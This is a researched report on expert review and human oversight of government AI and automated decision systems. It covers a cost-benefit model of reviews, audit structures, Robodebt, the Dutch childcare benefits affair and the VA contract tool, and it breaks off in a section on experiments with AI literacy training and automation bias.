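*V* = *p* × *d* × *a* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *a* × *D* − *C*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | Expected value of the review | to be found |
| *p* | Chance that the system has a serious defect | 0.1 |
| *d* | Chance that the reviewer detects a defect that exists | 0.8 |
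| *a* | Chance that the agency acts on the advice | 0.5 or 0.1 |
| *L* | Loss avoided by acting on a real defect | 50 million |
| *f* | Chance that the reviewer objects to a sound system | 0.1 |
| *D* | Cost of delaying a sound system | 2 million |
| *C* | Cost of the review | 0.5 million |

The first term is the benefit of stopping bad systems, and the second is the cost of mistakenly delaying good ones. If the agency acts on half of the advice, the benefit is 2 million, the mistaken delays cost 0.09 million and the review costs 0.5 million, so *V* is about 1.4 million. If the agency acts on only a tenth, *V* is about −0.1 million, so the review costs more than it gains even though the reviewer is just as skilled.

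Changing one assumption at a time shows what else matters:

| Change to the example | Value if the agency acts on half of the advice | Share of advice it must act on to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 million | 13% |
| Reviewer detects 40% of defects, not 80% | 0.4 million | 27% |
| Review comes late and can avoid a loss of only 20 million | 0.2 million | 35% |
| Reviewer objects to 30% of sound systems, not 10% | 1.2 million | 14% |
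| Chance of a serious defect is 1%, not 10% | −0.4 million | Never breaks even |

If a system is very unlikely to have a serious defect, a full review costs more than it is likely to save, even if the agency always follows the advice. This supports Canada's approach of requiring more scrutiny at higher impact levels, if the project team scores its own system honestly.

Ignoring the reviewer's advice can be rational for a manager who doesn't bear the whole loss from a defect. In the example, the reviewer objects correctly to 8% of all systems and mistakenly to 9%, so only 47% of objections are right. Missing a defect costs 25 times as much as delaying a sound system, so a manager who starts to discount objections after several false alarms would be making a mistake if the whole loss is counted. But acting on an objection makes sense to the manager only if the loss they count is above 2.25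 million. It may be lower if most of the 50 million falls on claimants whose payments stop and the manager counts only the agency's legal bills. A more persuasive report will not change this, but a forum that makes the manager answer for the claimants' losses might.

The formula leaves out some benefits of review. A project team that expects a competent review may test more carefully, which lowers *p* before the review begins. The formula also has the agency equally likely to act on correct and mistaken objections, although a manager with some technical training could tell some of them apart. Training managers can therefore make hiring reviewers more useful.

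### Inside the project or outside it

An expert who works inside the project hears about problems while they are still easy to fix, and can talk to the people who made the design choices. But the project manager may influence that expert's workload, appraisal and next post. After months of working on the design, the expert may also miss its flaws. An outside expert has less to lose by objecting, but usually arrives late and knows only what the team discloses.

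In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) argue for auditors who work for the organisation but examine the product independently. They note that outside audits tend to happen after launch, when the system has already affected people, and that outside auditors may see only its outputs. Internal auditors can examine training data and earlier versions of the model, and can help management decide to abandon a project.

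The audit procedure proposed by Raji and colleagues has five stages. The auditors first establish the system's purpose and likely social effects, then map the people and components involved and list the ways it could fail. They collect the development team's documents, test the system against the most important risks, and finally compare the results with the organisation's principles and agree a plan to fix the problems. Raji and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical tool that screens reports of child abuse. False alarms could overwhelm staff and separate families, and missed cases could leave a child in danger. The company might therefore delay or cancel the project at the last stage.

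They also acknowledge that internal auditors share the organisation's interests, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. The procedure also assumes that the company builds the system, so its auditors can see inside it. A benefits office that buys a fraud score may have no more access to the training data than an outside researcher. Unless the contract gives them access, the office's auditors could lack the information they need while still being dependent on the office.

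Many large organisations try to get the benefits of both positions with a structure called the three lines of defence. The first line is the managers who run a service and manage its risks. The second is specialist staff who help the managers do this and challenge how they do it. The third is internal audit, which reports to the governing body rather than to management. In a benefits agency, the three lines could be the programme office, the AI risk team and the audit department.

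*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) considers how AI developers could adopt the three lines of defense model and collects criticisms of it from other industries. Second-line staff may grow too close to the people they are supposed to challenge, or lack the skill to challenge them. They may not realise that they see only what the first line shows them. Staff in each line may also be less careful because the other lines exist.

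In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% reported that their organisation used the three lines model, although the survey excluded those who did not know the model. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Some evidence supports internal audit alone. For instance, in a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but this measures only their impressions. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) recommends that audit committees check whether the three lines work, with an external auditor if necessary.

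The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 text in April, puts less weight on organisational structure. Effective challenge still requires sufficient independence, but the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. This is sensible, since a separate department can still do poor work. But it might also give a bank an argument for cutting that department, particularly as supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The 2026 text also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it does not settle who should review an AI agent that handles casework at a bank.

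The less a deployer can trust its embedded expert's review, the more reason it has to pay for an outsider's as well. Suppose a second reviewer, on the same terms as the one in the example, catches 80% of the defects that the first missed. The deployer loses about 0.2 million on the second review if the first caught 80% of the defects, but gains about 0.6 million if the first caught only 40%, perhaps because the expert was afraid to object. A deployer therefore needs a way to check how good its internal reviews are, such as occasionally having an outsider repeat one.

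### Green's case against relying on human overseers

Many rules rely instead on the caseworker or judge who sees the system's output and makes the final decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress the official's discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green argues, largely from experiments, that people generally cannot do what these policies require.

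The second part of the argument is that policymakers worry less about whether a system is good enough to use if they believe a human will catch its errors. The agency's leaders and the vendor chose the system, but when something goes wrong, they can blame the person who accepted its output. The Austrian employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

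Green finds the same problem in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed it without the score. But a risk score serves a purpose only if it changes some sentences, so the court should have asked whether the score was accurate and fair enough to do that.

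This shows how having a human overseer can be used to justify a weak system, but not how often that happens. Some agencies might have bought the same software even if no rule had required oversight. Green also argues that even perfect overseers would make systems that violate people's rights seem legitimate. That argument will persuade only people who already think a particular use is wrong no matter how accurate the software is.

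Green's alternative, institutional oversight, moves the main decision to the period before adoption and has two stages:

1. The agency justifies the system in writing. It has to show that the use does not cross a "red line", that the decision does not need more individual judgement than an algorithm allows, and that the system is trustworthy enough for the stakes. If staff will oversee the output, the agency needs evidence that they can. Developers would first run experiments with laypeople, and then test the system with the officials who would use it.
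2. The agency publishes the justification, and the public or an elected body reviews it. The agency cannot use the system without approval.

For the second stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can adopt surveillance technology only if the council approves it after a public meeting. US state and federal agencies could adapt the procedure they use for new regulations, which requires them to invite comments and respond to them.

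The proposal would be much stricter than current US rules, which let an agency launch a fraud score without first showing that caseworkers notice its mistakes. But it could just shift the burden to institutions that also lack the skills. Agencies already short of technical staff would have to design behavioural experiments, and a city council would have to judge the results. Councillors who cannot tell a good experiment from a bad one might give a flawed system even more legitimacy than a caseworker's signature does.

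Institutional oversight partly addresses the shortage of expertise by using it more efficiently. In the worked example, one expert could examine the fraud score once, whereas human oversight requires somebody to catch the errors among 585 flagged claims. Green also puts the burden of proof on the agency. If the agency cannot find anyone to produce the evidence, it cannot use the system, so a shortage of skill should lead to fewer systems rather than worse ones. This works only if the approving body can recognise weak evidence.

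Agencies could also get expertise from outside. The Policing Project's *Six Steps Policymakers Can Take Now for Safer and More Effective AI* (2024) proposes state grants for partnerships with public universities, whose data scientists, lawyers and social scientists could help agencies design evaluations. This would be quicker than waiting several years for formal standards, but the agency would still need someone who could ask the researchers the right questions. Green concedes that getting robust public participation is still an open problem. The proposal seems workable for a few high-stakes systems, but an agency that applied it to every chatbot would soon run out of experts.

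### Does review take too long?

The current US administration regards slow adoption as a serious problem in itself. In a statement the White House (2025) published with its new AI policies, Greg Barbaccia of the Federal Chief Information Officer's office blamed the government's slow progress largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The White House promises in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that accountability for AI will follow the existing process for government IT, without new layers of approval.

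The public can benefit when agencies launch AI sooner. The same document describes software at the Department of Veterans Affairs that helps clinicians find nodules in lung cancer screening. If it works as described, each month it waits for approval will delay some patients' diagnoses. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, points out that AI can speed up routine work and free staff for complex cases. But Sill also warns that an untested system could wrongly mark an application as suspicious and delay someone's benefits, so launching sooner can make some claimants wait longer.

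Supporters of review add that agencies will not keep using AI for long if the public does not trust it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes state leaders who start planning how to introduce AI before they have decided whether to use it, and warns of waste, harm and public backlash. Tech Policy Press' *States Are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* extends the argument to companies, arguing that AI will not succeed commercially until people have assurances that it is safe. This is a plausible prediction, but still only a prediction. A failed system can destroy trust, but it is less clear that a technical review increases trust when most people will never hear about it.

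Mistaken objections cost only 0.09 million per review in the example, but the formula leaves out the time that sound AI systems spend waiting for a reviewer to approve them. If that wait costs about 1.6 million for each sound system, it cancels the whole value of the review. Critics of bureaucracy therefore have a better argument against the wait for review than against reviewers who object too often.

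Some of this delay does not improve safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* reports that adding AI guidance to existing procurement rules has made it hard for agencies and vendors to tell at what stage to do a risk assessment. Clearer instructions would save time without reducing scrutiny. An expert who joins at the start can also do much of the work while the team is still building or buying the system. Validation is harder to shorten, because the agency may need to wait for real outcomes to know whether the system was right.

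### One officer to promote AI and waive its safeguards

In US agencies, the Chief AI Officer both promotes AI and can waive its safeguards. The White House describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates", but this combination of roles predates the current administration. At least 57 agencies had filled the position by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

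Making the same officer responsible for promoting AI and managing its risks has some advantages. OMB has the officer give guidance on AI investments, so he or she should hear about projects early. Programme managers may be more willing to show their problems to a colleague who wants the project to succeed than to one whose only job is to find fault, and they may be more likely to accept that colleague's advice. They might soon stop consulting an officer who opposed every launch.

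The danger is that promoting AI changes the officer's advice. A successful launch is visible within months and counts towards the officer's goals, while harm to claimants may take years to emerge and may be hard to trace to a waiver. Suppose testing would delay a popular system until after the agency's deadline for AI adoption. The officer, who may have promised the agency's head that the system would be ready, must then decide whether the delay would "unacceptably hinder" essential work. Even an honest officer could easily misjudge how much the delay matters. In the three-lines model, the first line promotes a service and the second challenges its risks, so the officer is partly checking their own work.

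Publishing an agency's reasons for a waiver provides some protection because outside experts can question them, although a short summary may lack the technical detail needed to test them. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece by the lawyer Arthur Sidney, calls for officials with clear power to suspend a system. That power is less useful if the official who holds it also has a personal stake in keeping the system running.

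An agency could leave the Chief AI Officer in charge of adoption but require someone with no adoption targets, such as the head of privacy or civil rights, to co-sign waivers. The officer would keep the early access that makes the role useful. But the second official would need independent technical advice to avoid relying on the Chief AI Officer's account of the risk.

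## What inquiries into failed systems found

In some of the failures that inquiries examine, nobody involved in the decision knew what was wrong. In others, somebody knew and spoke up, but the people in charge did not heed the warning. Training staff or hiring experts can supply missing knowledge, but an agency that ignores the experts it already has may well ignore new ones.

### How Robodebt created false debts

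Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme in which Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) demanded money back from people it thought had under-reported their earnings while on welfare. The scheme began with pilots in 2015, and in November 2019 the government stopped basing debts on the scheme's method alone. A separate department, Social Services (DSS), was responsible for welfare policy. The software followed fixed rules, so it would not count as AI under current US federal policy.

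The fullest account is the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023). Its overview chapter, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces, explains how the scheme worked. DHS compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income each person had declared. If the two differed, it wrote to the person, telling them to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the tax figure, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year.

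Take someone who earns 1,300 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income:

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | 1,300 | 0 | 16,900 |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | 650 | 650 | 16,900 |
| Benefits | None | Full rate | |

After averaging, the person seems to have hidden 650 dollars of income in every fortnight on benefits. Suppose for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 150 dollars a fortnight. The system would calculate an overpayment of 250 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, or 3,250 dollars in all, and a 10% penalty would bring the debt to 3,575 dollars. But the person owes nothing, because Australian law bases entitlement on what someone earns in each fortnight. The mistake is easy to miss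 because the yearly total is correct.

If the employer had reported the exact six months of work, averaging would have given the right answer in this case. Averaging also works for people who earn steady wages all year, but many claimants do not. The Royal Commission's expert on the subject wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

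DHS had compared the same records for years, but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, staff picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and claimants had to disprove the debt themselves. Some had to account for wages from five years earlier, although the DHS website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

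Someone experienced in testing such systems could have found several problems before the full launch in September 2016. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted DHS, so averaging would probably be the normal outcome rather than a last resort. But DHS did not properly evaluate the pilots, and it put off testing the screens with users until 2017. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

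The savings estimate was also doubtful. DHS seems to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant hundreds of thousands of debts. But its staff had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years and probably recovered most of the money. The remaining files were not a random sample, so the earlier results were a poor guide to them.

In 2014, while the robodebt scheme was still a proposal, an assistant director in the DHS compliance branch expressed reservations about the lack of testing, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023).

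### Five years of warnings

Most of the documented warnings concerned the law, but they identified the same flaw as the arithmetic above. The Royal Commission traced them in detail:

| When | Who gave the warning | Their view | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS's own lawyers and policy staff | Averaging might conflict with the law, and the debts could be wrong | The March 2015 proposal for Cabinet left out averaging and claimed that the scheme required no new law |
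| December 2016 | Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations | Averaging was producing inaccurate debts, and DHS was penalising people it might never have reached | Ministers defended the scheme |
| While the scheme ran | Members of the appeals tribunal | Averaging alone could not prove a debt | DHS dealt with the individual cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | The law did not allow DHS to decide entitlement this way | DSS left the advice in draft |
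| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor | Averaging had no basis in statute | DHS tried to end one court case by recalculating the debt to zero, and sought a further opinion |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Averaged income could not establish a debt without other evidence | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

At first, the two departments contributed to the problem by not sharing what they knew. SBS, the Australian broadcaster, reported that DHS sought legal advice three times in 2015 without explicitly asking whether averaging was lawful, while DSS had relevant advice and did not hand it over. But DHS knew the conclusion, and in February 2015 its officials told ministers in writing that, according to DSS, the scheme would need new legislation. Within weeks, the Cabinet proposal no longer included that warning.

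Two inquiries have explained the disappearance differently. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that a DHS general manager had deliberately misled DSS officials by telling them the scheme would not use averaging. It accepted that this had reassured a senior DSS official, but found that the same official later misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It concluded that both officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015.

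The evidence about Morrison shows how easily senior decision-makers can miss a warning. The scheme was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. Ministers met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks and worked mainly from the finance department's summaries. In practice, a technical objection has to appear in the summary to influence such a meeting.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission also blamed the DHS compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, and a rushed timetable. The Commission thought competent, independent legal advice before the Cabinet meeting would very likely have stopped the scheme from going ahead without a change in the law. That seems plausible for early 2015, when no minister had yet defended the scheme in public. The same advice seems to have had much less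 effect once the scheme was running, since the departments repeatedly worked around later warnings.

The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews before then and 928,751 after. About 81% of the reviews therefore came after the government had good reason to stop. Better technical advice in 2018 could hardly have helped, since the department already had correct advice.

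The Ombudsman's investigation shows how a review can make things worse. The Ombudsman was independent but relied on the departments for the facts. DSS first supplied a new in-house opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, DSS officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that DHS had since changed the process. In April 2017, with much input from DHS staff, the Ombudsman reported that the debts raised by the system were accurate based on the available information. Ministers then cited the report against critics.

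The in-house lawyers could see the documents but were not independent enough. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, describes the Royal Commissioner's finding that the legal teams at both departments were "compromised". Tribunal members were independent and could set aside a debt, but only for the person who appealed. Their decisions were unpublished, so other claimants and outside experts could not easily see a pattern across them.

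The government eventually refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off another 1.751 billion in debts.

### What Australia has changed since

The government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, fully or in principle. It has carried out those that would have mattered most in 2015. By February 2026, budget proposals had to state whether they needed new legislation and include any legal advice on this. DHS's successor and DSS also have to document the assumptions and data behind proposals like Robodebt. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government had also implemented the recommendations on helping the Ombudsman with investigations and most of those on government lawyers. One of these addresses the unfinished 2018 advice by requiring departments to finalise draft advice within three months or record why they will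 not.

Rules on automation have come more slowly. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework under which departments would explain automated decisions in plain language and make business rules and algorithms available "to enable independent expert scrutiny". It also recommended that the government consider a body with the power to audit such systems. The federal AI Review Committee, which only gives advice, does not fill that role.

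*Automated Decision-Making Reform* (Attorney-General's Department, 2025) summarises a consultation on the framework that closed in January 2025. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government was still promising to develop it. The Attorney-General's Department explains that one law has passed, under which organisations covered by the Privacy Act must include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. This may tell a claimant that a computer was involved, but an outside expert would need much more detail to find an error like averaging.

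Officials who draft legislation also have clearer instructions. OPC, the office that drafts federal bills, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority if it makes administrative decisions under legislation. Kate Chaney (2026), an independent MP, went further in September 2026 by introducing a bill that would require human oversight of high-risk automated decisions and a right to quick review. According to the parliamentary tracker OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would also create a public register and give the Ombudsman audit functions.

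Another Australian welfare system had similar problems. The employment department began suspending automated penalties for jobseekers more than two years ago because of errors in the IT system and failures to implement social security policy correctly. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported in October that some of the most severe penalties were about to resume. The department promised IT changes and "improved guidance and training", but welfare advocates objected that it had not shown how it had dealt with unfair and unlawful decisions. Training may help staff notice a wrong penalty, but it will not correct software that applies the wrong rule. The public would need test results to judge whether the department has fixed the software.

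### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration's benefits office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefit. Around 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the 2020 investigation by the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

The office used a risk classification model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits staff should check by hand. Until July 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Some foreign residents had to meet extra conditions to qualify, so the office had a legitimate reason to check a person's status. The authority concluded that the office did not need nationality in the model for this, because it had less intrusive options, and that using it was discriminatory. Members of parliament's finance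 committee, Vaste commissie voor Financiën (2020), noted that the office had broken data protection law in three ways. In 2021 the authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros.

Deleting the nationality field would have solved only part of the problem, because the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number. People who move to the Netherlands as adults get this number much later in life than people born there, so a recent number can reveal that someone is an immigrant. The government did not explicitly discuss this indicator in its early letters to parliament about the model. Reviewers also missed a selection rule that used second nationality in a large internal review in 2019. An expert who knew about proxies would have looked for both, while a lawyer checking a list of forbidden fields might have missed the citizen service number.

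The model's data protection impact assessment came too late to help. Managers formally adopted it in March 2021, more than two years after the office removed the nationality indicator.

People outside the government had noticed signs of discrimination much earlier. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax administration kept parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A day-care centre in Almere complained after half its parents lost their benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin. That sample is small and does not show whether the model was responsible, but such a result should have led the office to compare its error rates between groups. Inside the government, a senior legal adviser wrote in 2017 that the office had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents, but the office did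 not follow the advice.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the following month. The office and the courts had applied the law in a way that meant parents who could not prove a small payment of their own might have to repay a whole year's benefit. A fairer model would have changed which families the office checked, but those families would still have faced the same rule. Technical safety expertise could have exposed the nationality problem, but someone also needed to question the policy.

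The office has since blocked staff from viewing second nationality, and planned to delete the data by the end of 2020, apart from one copy for investigators. Later, at parliament's request, the tax administration also examined whether it had selected people by postcode, surname, IP address or criminal tax records. Government auditors checked whether it had followed its own method and whether they could trace the results. The data protection authority observed the work, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took part. This is much closer to effective challenge than an internal review alone, but it came years after the families had paid.

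### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The best-documented American case from 2025 is a review of the Department of Veterans Affairs' contracts, which President Trump ordered in February to be done within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a program that used a language model to label contracts "munchable" if the department could cancel them. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and prompts. No inquiry with the power to compel evidence has published findings on the tool, so much of what is known depends on leaks and interviews.

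Lavingia's prompt asked the model to identify each contract's supplier, its services and who benefited. The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, which republished the analysis, quotes an instruction to spare medical records systems and IT "directly supporting patient care". To apply this test, a reviewer must know how a hospital uses a service, which the contract may not explain. ProPublica pointed out that neither Lavingia nor the model had that knowledge. The tool flagged, and the department later cancelled, a contract to maintain a gene sequencing device. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that researchers used such devices to develop cancer treatments.

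The model also got basic facts wrong. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000, according to a ProPublica story republished by Truthout. Noticing the error required no medical knowledge, since a thousand contracts with exactly the same value should make anyone suspicious.

Even with a 30-day deadline, DOGE could have tested the model in a simple way. The department's contract staff could have labelled 100 randomly chosen contracts without seeing the model's answers, which would have taken about 17 hours at ten minutes each. Comparing their labels with the model's would have given a rough error rate and shown which kinds of service the model misjudged.

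Lavingia acknowledged that "mistakes were made", but told ProPublica that the department cancelled no contract "without human review". The department's spokesman defended the vetting of contracts as common sense. Staff, however, said the process was so opaque that they could not tell who had made the final decision on particular contracts.

The published counts are not enough to judge whether human review worked. ProPublica reported that the tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts and that Democrats on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee counted 655 cancellations. Even if every cancelled contract came from the list, officials had acted on less than a third of the flags by the time of that count. They may have rejected many bad suggestions, or they may not have reviewed the rest yet. A low acceptance rate also does not show that they cancelled the right contracts. Members of Congress complained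 that the department's lists of cancelled contracts were incomplete and inaccurate, which makes the officials' choices hard to check.

### Missing knowledge and unheeded warnings

The three cases differ in what people knew and when:

| Case | Knowledge missing from the decision | Warnings that officials did not heed |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Social security law in the compliance branch; a proper evaluation of the pilots | Legal and policy advice from 2014; tribunal decisions; advice from outside lawyers |
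| Dutch benefits affair | A timely account of the model's privacy risks; apparently, recognition of every proxy for origin | Complaints from childcare providers; the legal adviser's memo of 2017 |
| Veterans Affairs tool | What the contracts were worth and how hospitals used them | No documented warning before the tool produced its list |

The Australian scheme started partly because of missing knowledge, and it lasted so long because warnings went unheeded. The Dutch affair partly follows the same pattern. A reviewer who joined during the design might easily have caught the averaging error or the nationality indicator. Three years later, the same reviewer would have needed the power to suspend the system, or a public forum where ministers had to answer the objection.

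In the Veterans Affairs case, the department already employed people who understood its contracts. DOGE needed to involve them before it produced the list and give them enough time to answer, which would not have required training them or hiring anyone new.

Much of the missing knowledge also did not require AI expertise. A payroll clerk could have explained why averaging fails, and the Almere day-care centre noticed a disparity without statistical tools. The Royal Commission recommended that the Australian agency consult frontline staff when designing programmes and that senior managers spend time serving the public. Technical specialists are more clearly needed to find proxies, design validation tests and estimate error rates.

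### Why disasters are a biased sample

These cases cannot show how often agencies ignore warnings, because inquiries follow disasters. An inquiry would rarely examine a project that ended at the pilot stage, such as Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 10 of 100 systems fail badly, and staff gave serious warnings about 8 of those 10. An inquiry into the failures would find that warnings preceded most of them. If staff also gave serious warnings about 45 of the 90 systems that turned out well, only 8 of the 53 systems they warned about, or 15%, failed. If they warned about only 9 of the successful systems, the figure would be 8 of 17, or 47%. Managers should take warnings seriously in both situations when the possible harm is great, but they would have much more reason to stop a project immediately in the second. They cannot learn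 which situation they are in from inquiries into failures alone.

Hindsight also makes the correct warning stand out. In 2014, DSS's lawyers were concerned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In 2017, another in-house lawyer supported averaging as a last resort. Readers now know that the courts later vindicated the 2014 opinion. This makes it harder to judge what officials knew at the time, but it does not excuse those who hid the earlier opinion or failed to seek a definitive one.

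Even extensive evidence may not resolve that question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had the Royal Commission's documents and heard 39 people over 35 days, yet it reached different conclusions about several of the same officials. This was partly because it had the narrower task of deciding whether their conduct was corrupt. Witnesses were also recalling meetings from up to a decade earlier, often with their own reputations at stake.

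Politics affects which failures get this scrutiny. Australia established its Royal Commission only after a change of government, nearly three years after ministers stopped relying on averaging alone.

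## Experiments on training and on human reviewers

Unlike an inquiry, an experiment can show whether trained staff catch more errors than untrained staff, if the researchers know which advice is wrong and assign the training at random.

A reviewer can err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. Experiments need to measure both errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every mistake and still be useless. Training is valuable if it helps reviewers tell good advice from bad. If it only makes them more suspicious, they will accept less wrong advice but also reject more correct advice.

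### Short lessons about AI

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a text that took about four minutes to read. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian school pupils, aged 18 or 19, to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer version that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The pupils then tried eight maths puzzles. For each one they saw ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong half the time, and chose whether to use it.

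Pupils who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group. With so few pupils, that difference could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%, and this difference was statistically significant. Overall, they made the right choice 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the other group. They thought they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they were about as confident in their answers as the other group.

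The value of this extra suspicion depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose caseworkers reacted to such a text exactly as the pupils did. In the worked example, 495 of the 585 flagged claims are honest, so the caseworkers would clear about 36 more honest claimants and let about 16 more frauds through. A benefit office might well accept that. But if an AI agent drafted 1,000 decisions and got 20 wrong, the caseworkers would catch one or two more errors and reject about 174 more correct drafts.

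Some earlier experiments had been more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite Chiang and Yin (2021), who reduced over-reliance with a short warning that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data, and Morrill and Noetel (2023), whose five-minute text reduced both mistakes. The results may differ because Chiang and Yin told people about a specific weakness, which gave them a clue about when to doubt the advice, while a general warning that ChatGPT can be wrong does not.

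*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants classified images with the help of AI advice that became less accurate partway through. Some participants had instructions to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. According to TRR 318, the research centre that ran the project, the instruction did not improve performance and tended to make it worse.

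Longer and more practical lessons may work better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues studied a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, then practised checking and revising prompts. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of them left out important information.

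The workshop made pupils less likely to accept poor prompts (52%, against 67% in the comparison group) and more likely to ask a follow-up question when they did accept one (59% against 28%). They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

This is some of the better evidence for training, but it has weaknesses. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability beforehand. The analysis covers 76 pupils who attended the workshop and 40 who did not, and leaves out 27 who attended but missed the test. Nobody tested the pupils again after a few months.

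Clerc and colleagues also found that pupils' own ratings of their knowledge and habits did not predict how they behaved or how well they scored. Employers who evaluate a course by asking staff whether they found it useful could be similarly misled. Other experiments also measure outcomes far removed from catching an error. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who role-played the training of a language model scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, against 51.4 for a control group, but rated themselves no better at recognising AI persuasion. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested an animation and a set of images on 592 Australian adults and mainly measured whether they intended to ask ChatGPT risky health questions.

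Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. The researchers did not assign that knowledge at random, so the result does not show that taking a course on AI makes people overconfident. But it is a reason to measure confidence separately from skill.

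### Physicians with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half received unaltered advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

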